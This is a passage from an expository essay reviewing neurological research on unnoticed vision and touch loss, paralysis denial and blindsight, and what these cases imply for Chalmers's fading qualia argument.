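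Michel and colleagues describe one glaucoma patient who remarked, "If I had symptoms, I might be worried", and others who claimed that their sight was better than before they had glaucoma. These remarks come from a study of why patients don't follow their treatment. They are not clear reports of what seeing was like, because the patients may have been judging how well they could read or get about.

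### Loss of touch

Stroke patients can also lose feeling on one side of the body without knowing it. In the study mentioned above, Marcel and colleagues compared what patients said about their sense of touch with their actual impairments. In the group with damage on the right side of the brain, 66 per cent were unaware of impaired touch in the leg, compared with 19 per cent in the group with damage on the left. The two groups were much closer for the arm.

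Some patients have been unaware of lost touch but aware of lost vision, and others the reverse. People can therefore fail to notice losses in senses other than sight. A general failure of self-knowledge would not explain this pattern, because the same person can be right about one sense and wrong about another.

### Finding out

People with these conditions seldom discover the loss by reflecting on what they see. Michel and colleagues note that in many cases, including hemianopia and colour loss, patients find out only when they fail a test they expected to pass. The usual test for hemianopia is perimetry, in which a patient looks at a fixed point and signals whenever a light appears elsewhere. Patients who learn that they missed every light on the left have good reason to change their minds, and many do.

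Everyday failures can also serve as tests, as they did for the woman with the cockroach. *Training eye movements for visual search in individuals with macular degeneration* describes people who learned more about their scotomas during training. One man, whose scotoma was at the top right, noticed for the first time that the financial news showed share prices in that corner of the screen. Another had thought his scotoma was mostly at the top left, but realized he was missing things across the upper part of his vision.

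Some people remain unaware of hemianopia for months despite repeated demonstrations. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who had lost the upper half of his visual field after a stroke and insisted that nothing was wrong with his sight. According to Azouvi and Peskine, some people who are unaware of a paralysed limb admit the weakness while the examiner is demonstrating it, then deny it again a few minutes later.

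When patients do accept the loss, their acceptance is good evidence that they reason soundly, but weaker evidence that they have learned something directly about their experience. Perimetry shows which lights a patient missed. The patient may then conclude that their experience of the left side has gone, but they infer this from the test result.

### How close these people come to Joe

The patients with hemianopia probably do have reduced experience. The brain may fill in a little of the missing half near the midline, but Michel and colleagues know of no evidence that it fills in an entire half of the field. Macular degeneration is less clear. Fletcher and colleagues mention the common hypothesis that the brain completes the scene across the gap, as it does for the natural blind spot in each eye. If that is right, a patient looking at a wall may experience it as unbroken and be correct to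 say that they see no hole, even though they are wrong about their eyes.

Patients who deny a loss of sight may also differ from Joe in what they believe. A patient with hemianopia who says that their sight is fine has a false belief about what they can see, but they may have no belief at all about their experience on the left, since nothing there has caught their attention. Joe has a specific false belief about his experience, that it is vivid when it is pale. It is easier to see how a rational person could fail to notice an absence than how they could make Joe's mistake.

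These people reason much better than most patients with Anton's syndrome. Klingbeil and colleagues found no sign that their unaware patients were more generally impaired than the others. Fletcher and colleagues did not report tests of reasoning, but all their patients understood and completed the visual field test. If the noticing premise says that a clear-headed person will quickly notice any large loss of experience, unnoticed hemianopia is strong evidence against it. But Chalmers can reply, as he can about Anton's syndrome, that the patients' loss of function explains their mistake.

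None of these patients has all other functions intact, and researchers can measure what they have lost. Fletcher and colleagues asked their patients to read blocks of 16 unrelated words and letters. Patients without a scotoma made an average of 1.0 errors per block, those with some awareness of a scotoma made 3.3, and those completely unaware of one made 5.4. Joe would make no more errors than he did before his neurons were replaced, so he would never get the kind of evidence that leads these patients to discover their loss.

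## What does it take to notice a loss?

People who lose part of their sight mostly find out by failing at something, such as a test or trying to step on a cockroach. One would expect a person who has stopped seeing half of the world to be able to tell just by looking, and several researchers have tried to explain why looking isn't enough. Their theories bear on the fading qualia argument because they describe what would have to happen in a person's head before the person noticed that their experience had changed.

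### Losses that people have to discover

According to an intuitive view of introspection, people know their own experience directly, without inference. Michel and colleagues describe this as translating an experience straight into a belief about it. On this view, if someone's experience lost its colours, their beliefs about it would change at once.

Levine, the neurologist whose patient shouted that he could see well, proposed instead in 1990 that the changes a sensory loss brings to experience are not immediately obvious, and that the person has to discover them by inference. Someone who has lost the left half of their visual field does not see a grey or black area there, because no signal arrives from the left. Similarly, the space behind sighted people's heads doesn't look dark to them. To discover the loss, the person has to fail at something, remember the failure, connect it with others,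 and conclude that the cause is their sight and not the lighting or their own carelessness.

If Levine is right, a rational person could be unaware of hemianopia for a day or two because they had not yet collected enough evidence. Someone with a poor memory might never put the evidence together, which would explain why confusion so often accompanies Anton's syndrome. Patients who stay unaware for months while doctors repeatedly show them what they are missing are harder to explain. Levine's proposal also needs an account of how a single failure leads the brain to change a belief.

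### Comparing sight with what one expected

The cognitive awareness model offers such an account. Researchers first developed it to explain why some people with Alzheimer's disease do not know that their memory is failing. According to the model, the brain keeps a record, called the personal database, of how well the person usually does at various tasks. A mechanism called the comparator checks each new performance against this record. If the performance is worse, the comparator updates the record and signals a metacognitive awareness system, and the person becomes aware of the problem.

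A person can therefore remain unaware of a loss because the comparator fails to detect it, because the record never changes, or because the awareness system does not respond. The psychologists Morris and Mograbi later added separate comparators for particular senses and for movement. A fault in the visual comparator would leave a person unaware only of their visual loss, while a fault in the general comparator would affect awareness of every ability.

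Michel and colleagues think the model is incomplete for vision because the visual comparator could fail to signal a mismatch for very different reasons, and because the model does not account for hallucinations or filling-in. In their own framework, a person notices a loss of sight in four steps.

1. The eyes or the visual parts of the brain deliver poor input, or none.
2. The brain forms an expectation of what normal vision would deliver, drawing on memories of past sight.
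3. It compares the input with the expectation, and a mismatch produces an error signal.
4. Metacognition combines the error signal with the person's existing beliefs about their sight, and the person concludes that something is wrong.

Until an error signal arrives and takes effect, the person keeps believing their sight is fine. Michel and colleagues sum this up as "no news is good news". They built the framework from published cases and laboratory work on metacognition, so its fit with those cases supports it only modestly. The framework is stronger where it makes a prediction that other accounts don't.

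### Filling-in mistaken for sight

Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice it because the brain fills the gap with content it generates. This content matches what the brain expected, so there is no error signal.

Michel and colleagues suggest that vivid mental imagery also hides blindness from some people with Anton's syndrome. H.S., who described scissors that were under the table, is the clearest candidate. Imagery would hide her blindness only if her reality monitoring had failed as well. Researchers have also suggested that such failures contribute to unawareness of other impairments, including paralysis.

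This account fits few patients, and those few are not much like Joe, because people with such vivid imagery may have lost little experience.

### Expectations that are lost or drift

When a doctor asks a patient whether anything is wrong with their sight, the patient may try to remember how things used to look. Remembering this probably depends on some of the same brain areas as seeing. If a stroke has destroyed those areas, the remembered view may lack the same part as the present one, so the patient will find no difference between them. Michel and colleagues offer this explanation for why patients may not notice hemianopia or loss of colour vision, and why patients with Anton's syndrome who report no imagery may not notice that they are blind.

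The man who saw only grey remembered that spinach is green, but a person can know this fact without being able to picture the colour. His answer doesn't show that he could still form a visual expectation, which would count against the theory. H.S. and the patients whom Chatterjee and Southwood tested are more difficult cases for it, since they could picture things despite severe damage to the visual cortex, so visual imagery can survive damage that takes away sight. One could test the explanation by asking people with hemianopia to imagine a familiar scene, and checking whether those unaware of their loss leave out the blind side more often than those aware of it.

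Glaucoma and macular degeneration begin in the eye, so patients should still be able to form expectations. Michel and colleagues suggest that because these diseases usually develop over years, sight barely changes from month to month, and patients come to expect the poorer vision they now have. Michel and colleagues compare this with healthy people's failure to notice a large change to a picture when it happens slowly.

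The framework also predicts that people will detect a partial loss more easily than a complete one. A person with some working visual cortex can still form an expectation and find that the input falls short of it, while someone with none can do neither. Michel and colleagues support this with cases in which patients became aware of blindness or colour loss as their sight began to return, including the man who saw only grey.

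The recovery cases give the prediction some support, but a patient whose sight is returning has also had more time to bump into things, and any confusion after the stroke may have cleared. Other evidence seems to go against the prediction. Verrey's patient had lost colour vision in only half of the visual field and still did not know it. Among people with glaucoma, those with milder loss tended to miss the gap in a printed grid. The prediction makes more sense if it is about how much of the ability to form expectations survives. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and leaves that ability largely intact, so a greater loss should produce a greater mismatch between what people expect and what they see. Verrey's patient still doesn't fit, unless the damage also took away the ability to imagine colour on the affected side.

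### When metacognition is impaired

A person might also receive an error signal and still not change their mind. Michel and colleagues distinguish this from the cases above, in which metacognition may be working normally but receives no signal that would reveal the loss.

In the few patients with Anton's syndrome whose damage lies between the eyes and the visual cortex, the cortex should still supply an expectation, so a mismatch ought to arise. These patients also have damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which researchers connect with metacognition. That may explain why the mismatch has no effect. About 75 per cent of people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks this part of the brain and the temporal lobes, are also unaware of their illness, but dementia impairs much besides metacognition, so their unawareness may have other causes.

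Impaired metacognition need not come from brain damage. Some of Klingbeil and colleagues' unaware patients may always have been overconfident, and a weak error signal might not be enough to change an overconfident person's mind.

Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, also treat the denial of blindness as a metacognitive problem. They conclude that damage to both occipital lobes is not enough to cause the denial, and that it may also depend on damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes. But Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues (2007), in *Anton’s Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection*, describe a patient whose damage was confined to the left occipital lobe and the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. They suggest that disconnecting the occipital lobes from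 other regions can be enough to cause the denial.

Lesions in different places might have the same effect if they disrupt the same network. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023), Isaiah Kletenik, who also worked on the 2024 framework, and his colleagues analysed 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, in people who were aware of the problem and people who weren't. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each damaged spot. Lesions that left people unaware of vision loss were connected to the posterior cingulate cortex and to visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex. Lesions that left people unaware of weakness were connected to a different set of regions, but both kinds were connected to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the precuneus, which plays a part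 in judging one's own memories.

Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, used a similar method and found that Anton's syndrome combined damage to the visual cortex on both sides with disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention. Patients may therefore be unable to attend to what is missing. Some stroke patients ignore one side of space, a condition called neglect. But neglect and unawareness of hemianopia can each occur without the other. Inattention to one side also doesn't explain why people can be unaware of colour loss or of a gap in the centre of their sight.

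Both network studies inferred patients' disconnections from healthy brains rather than measuring them in the patients. The findings also don't show which step has failed. Researchers have linked the prefrontal and cingulate cortex both to metacognition in general and to reality monitoring, so damage to their connections would be expected under either explanation.

### Paralysed people who say they have moved

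Hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, offers a second test of the idea that awareness depends on comparison. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* cites rates of unawareness of the paralysis of 18 per cent in the first week and 5 per cent at six months. A patient described in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* always claimed that she could move her paralysed left arm without any problem. When asked to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied.

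*Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, describes an existing comparison model of ordinary movement. The brain uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict what the movement will feel and look like, and a comparator checks this prediction against the signals that come back from the body. A person's awareness of having moved depends mainly on the prediction, and healthy people often don't notice a discrepancy unless it is large enough.

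Researchers have three rival explanations of what goes wrong. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients form no intention to move, so they make no prediction that the arm's stillness could contradict. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed that the prediction is normal but that information about the still arm does not reach the comparator. Anna Berti and colleagues think the stroke has damaged the comparator itself.

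To separate these explanations, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested eight people with paralysis of the left arm, four of whom were unaware of it. They used a realistic rubber hand, which the patients took to be their own. In some trials the patients tried to move their left hand, in others they expected an experimenter to move it, and in the rest they expected no movement. The rubber hand sometimes stayed still when a patient had tried to move, and the experimenters asked, "Did your left hand move?"

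The unaware patients were more likely than the aware patients to say that a motionless hand had moved, but only when they had intended to move it themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it had not moved. The aware patients never claimed that the still hand had moved. Neglect doesn't explain the difference, because the hand was in the same place throughout. A general inability to notice contradictions doesn't explain it either, because the patients noticed them when they expected the experimenter to move the hand. The result counts against Heilman's account, because intention made the patients' answers less accurate, and it suggests that their predictions overrode what they saw.

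The study was very small, with four people in each group. The reported difference between the groups was U = 16, P < 0.001. A rank test on groups of this size cannot give a P value below about 0.014, so the published figure must be based on some other count, perhaps of individual trials.

Another experiment supports the claim that these patients can still predict their movements. Jenkinson and two colleagues showed people pictures of a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. Participants then grasped a real handle, using the good hand as a stand-in for the paralysed one because the two hands are mirror images. Answers for the paralysed arm matched the actual grip about 80 per cent of the time, and the eight unaware patients did as well as the ten aware ones. Both groups did worse than healthy people.

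A study of epilepsy patients supports Heilman's view. The patients received an injection that temporarily paralysed one side of the body and left them unaware of the paralysis. Trying to move the arm improved awareness in three of the four patients, and the fourth also needed to see the result. This also fits Levine's proposal, since the patients learned about the paralysis by trying to move and failing. But Jenkinson and Fotopoulou say that Levine's theory, which attributes unawareness of paralysis to sensory loss combined with poor thinking, has not survived direct tests. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* concludes that loss of feeling in the limb may be necessary for the unawareness but is not sufficient.

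Paralysis and blindness seem to go unnoticed for nearly opposite reasons. In hemianopia, the brain may have no expectation to compare with the missing input, while in paralysis it has a strong expectation of movement that overrides the evidence that the arm is still. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe some paralysed patients as having an experience as if they were moving. If so, these patients' reports are wrong about the arm but roughly right about the experience, and the patients are not exceptions to the noticing premise.

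But a fault in one comparator cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why a patient who has fallen several times while trying to walk still believes they can. Some patients who overrated their own walking answered correctly when an examiner asked how well the examiner would walk in the patient's state. Another patient, who was severely unaware of her paralysis, accepted it immediately and permanently after watching a video of herself failing to use her left arm. Perhaps she could judge the video correctly because she was not trying to move at the time.

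### Denial as a way of coping

In the 1950s, Weinstein and Kahn argued that people deny an illness to protect themselves from distress. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they asked relatives and close associates what patients had been like before falling ill. Patients who were unaware of their condition had more often dealt with difficulties by denying them. The relatives and associates gave these accounts after the illness began, so the patients' behaviour at that point may have influenced what these people remembered.

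Emotion may well play some part in failing to notice paralysis. After she recovered, the woman who watched the video said she had kept hoping she could move, and her mood worsened when she accepted that she could not. This could mean that hope helped maintain her mistaken belief, or only that learning about the paralysis upset her.

Michel and colleagues reject denial as the explanation of unnoticed hemianopia and eye disease because these patients generally accept the loss once shown objective proof, which someone avoiding the truth would be expected to resist. It is also hard to see why people would hide a central blind area from themselves while attending a clinic for the poor sight it caused. Denial remains possible for some patients with Anton's syndrome, especially those who keep claiming to see despite repeated proof that they cannot.

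### Glaucoma, hemianopia and Joe

In glaucoma, a person's expectation of what they will see declines along with the visual input, so the two nearly match at any given time. A printed grid can reveal the loss because the person knows that its lines continue all the way across, and the disease doesn't change that expectation.

A stroke that causes hemianopia happens too suddenly for the patient's expectations to drift, but it may remove those expectations along with the visual input, leaving nothing to compare. Perimetry doesn't depend on that comparison, because the patient can work out the loss from the result by ordinary reasoning. If they still won't accept the result, their metacognition may be impaired as well.

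In Joe, every step of the comparison still functions as it did before the replacement began. The chips leave the input unchanged, and the memory systems that supply his expectation of how a bright red uniform should look work as they always did. The input matches the expectation, so no error signal arises and he continues to believe that his experience is vivid.

Joe could not notice the loss by comparing the pale red he now experiences with the bright red he remembers. Whatever his memory of red is like for him, he will reach the same conclusion as the original person, because his functional organization does not allow him to form a new belief.

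The chips are a little like filling-in, because they supply the signals that the rest of the brain expects. But when people look at a wall, they seem to experience it as unbroken even at the natural blind spot, so experience appears to accompany the substitute signals there. If it also accompanied the chips' signals, Joe's red would still be bright, as Chalmers believes.

Chalmers's defenders can point out that, on the comparison models, every mistaken patient has a fault in at least one of the steps. Critics can reply that if people notice changes only by comparing signals, their beliefs about their experience are reliable only as long as experience and signals change together. The models don't settle whether experience could fade while the signals stayed the same, because researchers infer what patients have stopped experiencing from the same damage that changed the signals.

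## What does blindsight show about sight and experience?

Most of the patients described so far believed that they saw more than they did. People with blindsight, by contrast, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they respond correctly to things shown there more often than they would by chance. Many scientists and philosophers conclude that vision can guide behaviour without any experience. That conclusion matters for the fading qualia argument because Joe's abilities are supposed to have outlasted his experience. Critics of the conclusion think that people with blindsight do have visual experience, but that it is poor and unfamiliar, and they are reluctant to call it seeing.

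### Guessing correctly

Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the word "blindsight", and his colleagues published the classic experiments in 1974. Their patient, D.B., had damage to the right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, they first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. He did much better when he reached for the light with a finger, especially if the light was large. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal from vertical lines, well above chance.

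In a forced-choice test, the patient has to pick from a fixed set of answers, such as "horizontal" or "vertical", instead of saying whether they saw anything. In another version, a stimulus appears in one of two short intervals and the patient has to say "first" or "second". With two options, someone with no information would be right about half the time.

The most studied patient is G.Y., who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident when he was eight. This left him with hemianopia on the right, except for a small area at the centre of his sight. Phillips reviews the experiments with him in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). In some conditions, G.Y. judged which way a stimulus was moving almost perfectly. When Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black disc in one of two intervals, he picked the correct interval 98 per cent of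 the time at one position and 97 per cent at another.

These abilities are narrower than they sound. D.B. could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from most rectangles, so he had probably told X from O by the angles of the lines. G.Y. could name a patch as red or green almost without error, but not if the experimenters uncovered it slowly. He scored 92 per cent at telling red from blue, but 48 per cent when he kept his eyes shut until the colour was on the screen. He seems to have been responding to the sudden change when a colour appeared, which is stronger for some colours than for others.

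Many people with similar brain damage have no such ability. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, patients with hemianopia performed at chance when detecting stimuli in the blind field and when judging shapes or the emotion or gender of faces. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* compared brain scans from 39 patients with their results on up to three tests. Damage to an area that processes motion and to the fibres that carry signals to the cortex predicted how much vision remained, but the amount of damage to primary visual cortex did not. Much of the debate about blindsight therefore depends on a few unusual people, especially G.Y.

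### Nothing, or a feeling of something

Weiskrantz distinguished type 1 blindsight, in which the person reports no awareness of the stimulus, from type 2, in which they report a feeling that something happened but say they did not see it. The same person may show both types, reporting nothing on one trial and a feeling on the next. In Kentridge's experiment, G.Y. reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent of trials at the two positions where he did well.

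Patients struggle to describe the feelings. D.B. said that an O felt "smooth" and an X "jagged". Another of Weiskrantz's patients, E.Y., could reach for a light but said it looked "like nothing at all". G.Y. compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and another time to a mouse under a blanket.

On the standard reading, type 1 blindsight is visual processing without any experience. A rival reading, which John Campion and colleagues suggested in 1983, is that patients have weak conscious vision and set a high standard for reporting it.

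### How a cautious person can seem blind

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions about faint signals, separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say they have. Even when nothing is there, the visual system has some activity, called noise, that varies at random. A stimulus raises the average level of activity. The size of this increase, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is the person's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). To answer yes or no, the person also needs a criterion, a level of activity above which they will say "seen".

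Suppose that d′ is 1.5 and the criterion is 3 standard deviations above the noise average. On trials with a stimulus, the activity averages 1.5 standard deviations above the noise average, so the criterion is still 1.5 standard deviations higher. If the activity follows a bell curve, it exceeds the criterion on about 7 per cent of these trials and on about one in 740 blank trials. If half the trials contain a stimulus, the person answers correctly about 53 per cent of the time, which looks like guessing.

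Suppose the same person is given a forced choice between two intervals. They need no criterion, because they can pick the interval with more activity. Activity is higher in the correct interval by 1.5 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 because both levels vary. The person is right whenever this difference is above zero. The probability is Φ(1.5/√2), or Φ(1.06), which is about 86 per cent, where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

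So the same signal can lead someone to choose correctly 86 per cent of the time and yet say "seen" on only 7 per cent of the trials that contain a stimulus. In their debate about unconscious perception, Phillips and Block call this difficulty the "problem of the criterion". It affects any study that treats a person's "no" as evidence that they experienced nothing.

G.Y.'s criterion was close to the one in the example. Psychologists usually measure a criterion from the midpoint between the noise average and the stimulus average, which puts the example's criterion at 2.25. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that G.Y.'s was 1.867 when he had to answer yes or no. With that criterion and a d′ of 1.5, he would say "seen" on about 13 per cent of stimulus trials.

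Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, suggest how a criterion could become so strict. Damage to the visual cortex weakens both signal and noise, but the person may go on using the criterion that suited their vision before the damage. The expectations discussed above also no longer fit what a patient's eyes and brain deliver, but here the mismatch makes the person report too little.

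On the 93 per cent of stimulus trials in which the person says "not seen", they may have a faint experience that falls short of their standard for saying "seen", or they may have none. The calculation is compatible with both readings of blindsight.

### Vision too poor to call seeing

Phillips thinks that people with blindsight have a severely degraded experience whenever they respond better than chance. If so, they should report more experiences when the question makes reporting easier, and there is evidence that they do. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed bright spots in G.Y.'s blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it, but when they told him to press it whenever he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. Weiskrantz had found the same change in E.Y.

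Offering more possible answers has a similar effect. In one experiment, a patient called S.L. could say only that she had seen a stimulus or that she had guessed. In another, she rated her experience on a four-level scale, and she reported a weak experience on many trials that she would otherwise have called guesses. When she reported no experience at all, she performed at chance.

Phillips also suggests why patients would deny an experience they were having. If their blind-field vision contains no objects, shapes or colours, only a sense that one region stands out, "seeing" is a poor word for it. G.Y. had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood. He also regularly took part in research famous for seeming to show vision without awareness, so he may have sensed which answer researchers expected. These suggestions are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

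A remark by G.Y. supports this reading. When the stimuli were very faint, he said his awareness score ought to be "minus one or minus two". Unawareness doesn't come in degrees, so by "unaware" he may have meant very dimly aware.

The same reasoning can explain a result that many take as evidence of unconscious vision. Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. a striped square in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the part where it had *not* appeared. With high-contrast squares in the blind field, he wrongly named the square's actual place 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when told to choose it (64 per cent). Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have avoided the square if he had been conscious of it. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have kept choosing the place with the stronger signal unless he judged that he had seen the square. With such a strict standard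 for seeing, he would seldom have switched.

### Awareness of something, but not of what

In their 2021 reply, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, the philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains what the patients can do. For example, a patient can't tell whether a line was horizontal or vertical just from a feeling that something happened on the right. If the patient gets the orientation right, and the feeling carries no information about orientation, some other visual information must be guiding the answer.

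They think S.L.'s results support them, because she performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting some awareness on more than half the trials. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, the study itself, also reports trials on which nothing appeared. S.L. said she had no experience on 99 per cent of these when judging orientation, but on only 70 per cent when judging contrast. Her reports did depend on whether a stimulus was there, as one would expect on either reading. The disagreement is about whether she was aware of the particular feature she had to judge.

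Michel and Lau also rely on an experiment in which Persaud, Lau and others weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s sighted side until he scored equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Under the simple model, if his sensitivity was the same on both sides, his criterion must have been about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. General caution or boredom can't easily explain this gap, because both figures come from the same person in the same experiment.

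G.Y. also bet money on his answers. He placed high bets as often for the blind side as for the sighted side, but his blind-side bets were a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he was doing well overall but could not tell which individual answers were right.

Phillips points out that equal scores do not imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, and will do as well as a driver who sees red. G.Y.'s experience on the two sides could differ so much that he would naturally apply a stricter standard to one of them. Michel and Lau find this explanation ad hoc. G.Y.'s reported awareness also changed within the blind field when the experimenters altered a stimulus's speed, contrast or position, without a matching change in his performance. It is hard to see why experiences that he uses equally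 well should count as visual in one place but not another.

### A criterion that moves

If a strict criterion were the whole explanation, researchers could correct for it. In the example above, they could recover a sensitivity of 1.5 from the yes-or-no answers alone by working out how far the criterion must lie from each average. Azzopardi and Cowey compared G.Y.'s sensitivity in yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks, allowing for the advantage of having two intervals. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, as Phillips would expect. For still ones, it was higher in the forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two macaques, but only in the damaged half of the visual field.

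Azzopardi and Cowey proposed that G.Y.'s criterion shifts from trial to trial. A shifting criterion affects the calculation in the same way as extra noise. If the criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true sensitivity of 1.5 would look like about 1.06 in the yes-or-no task. The forced choice would be unaffected because it needs no criterion.

The two sides disagree about why the criterion moves. Phillips thinks that G.Y. has had little practice using still images on his blind side, so he has few past judgements to keep his criterion steady. Michel and Lau suggest that he has no experience of still stimuli to base a criterion on, so he keeps trying new ones. Phillips's explanation requires G.Y. to have had practice using motion on his blind side. Michel and Lau admit that he might get this practice in everyday life, but nobody has shown that he does.

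This reflects a larger disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips takes it to be the level of activity at which someone is willing to answer "yes", so activity below it may still produce an experience. Michel and Lau propose that the brain also has a perceptual criterion, which activity must reach to produce any experience. Brain cells that respond to elephants, for example, occasionally fire when no elephant is present, and nobody supposes that this gives us faint experiences of elephants. In support, they cite a study in which altering the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of mice made the mice more or less ready to respond to a stimulus, with little change in sensitivity. Because the alterations varied unpredictably from one presentation to the next, the mice were unlikely to have deliberately changed their strategy.

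The mouse study makes it plausible that a shift in criterion can begin in the visual system, but it does not show that the mice's experience shifted, because nobody knows what they experienced. Changing the question from "see" to "aware" seems more likely to alter what G.Y. was willing to say than what he experienced. But Michel and Lau can answer that people sometimes know something has appeared from other effects, such as their own eye movements, and that asking whether they were "aware" prompts them to report this.

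### Eight patients and their eyes

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing in cerebral blindness* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that does not depend on what patients say. The study tested eight people who were blind in part of the visual field after brain damage, recording changes in pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements when an image appeared. As a group, the four patients who often reported seeing or sensing images in the blind area showed weakened versions of the normal responses. The other four, as a group, showed none.

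A 63-year-old man, labelled P4, missed every target in his blind area, but his eyes responded to the images, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt movement or a vibration there but thought it happened at random. They repeated the test and asked him to press a key whenever he had such a sensation, whether or not he thought an image had caused it. He then responded to 54 per cent of the targets and never pressed the key when nothing was there. He was surprised to learn that he could "see" on that side.

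P4's "no" in the first test was therefore poor evidence that he experienced nothing, which supports Phillips. He said no partly because he was reluctant to use the word "see", and partly because he did not know that his sensations had anything to do with the images. He also judged the orientation of the targets correctly on 34 of 54 trials (63 per cent) and put this down to "instinct". His case is consistent with Michel and Lau's suggestion that a patient can feel that something is there while other information guides judgements about what it is.

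Another patient, a 72-year-old woman, had blinks and small eye movements that responded to images on her blind side much as they did on her sighted side, though she rarely reported experiencing anything. Kronemer and colleagues acknowledge that unconscious processing may have caused these responses. If so, researchers cannot use eye responses to tell when a patient is having an experience. Kronemer's team also could not reliably tell image trials from blank trials using eye responses in the blind field, even in the group that often reported sensations.

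According to *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, an undated paper on Phillips's website, improved measurements will not end the dispute while researchers disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel warns that many procedures set such a strict standard for counting perception as unconscious that they would miss some unconscious perception if it existed. Researchers also often try to hold signal strength constant while comparing conscious with unconscious perception. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests this may be like studying the effects of height while controlling for bone length. Michel and Lau answer that blindsight separates consciousness from signal strength, but Schwitzgebel finds this too simple.

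### Superblindsight

In 1995, Block imagined a patient with what he called superblindsight. People with ordinary blindsight guess what is in their blind field only when an experimenter asks them to. Block's patient learns to prompt himself, and eventually the information comes to him without a prompt. When an X appears in his blind field, the thought that there is an X there occurs to him, as the answer to a problem might, and he can reason about it and act on it. He has no visual experience of the X, and he says so. Block used this case to separate having an experience from having information available for reasoning, speech and action.

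As far as anyone knows, nobody has superblindsight. Judging by his bets, G.Y. still couldn't tell very well which of his blind-side answers were right, even after years of experiments. When patients do become confident that something is there, they usually report some awareness of it too, so they are doubtful examples of knowledge without experience. T.N., a patient who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it. But a person can avoid an obstacle without thinking that it is there, and Phillips notes that the case is controversial.

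A monkey's behaviour came closer to Block's example. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls working with Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed completely blind when Humphrey met her, but seven years later she was using her vision unprompted to run around a complex arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. But Block's example also requires a subject who denies having visual experience, and, as *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* points out, monkeys cannot explicitly deny perceiving something.

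Block mentioned an even more extreme case, a "super-duper-blindsighter" whose blind side works as well as his sighted side. Even this person would regard his two sides differently, whereas Joe doesn't distinguish the experiences he has lost from those he has kept.

### How blindsight differs from Joe's condition

Blindsight meets the condition that experience is reduced, whether patients have no visual experience of some stimuli, as on the standard reading, or very poor experience of them, as on Phillips's. There is also no sign that G.Y. or D.B. reasoned badly.

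Blindsight does not meet the condition that beliefs and reports deny the loss. Patients with blindsight know they have lost sight, and some are surprised to learn how much they can still do. Because they know about the loss, they are less like Joe than patients with Anton's syndrome are. On the standard reading, G.Y. is right when he says he experienced nothing, so he is not an exception to the noticing premise.

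On Phillips's reading, blindsight patients report less experience than they have, whereas Joe reports more than he has. A patient who has a dim impression and declines to call it seeing has made no mistake about their experience, but one who sincerely believes that they experienced nothing would be an exception to Chalmers's principle that people can generally tell what experiences they have. G.Y.'s "minus one or minus two" suggests that he could detect some of the differences, but it is one remark about one set of stimuli.

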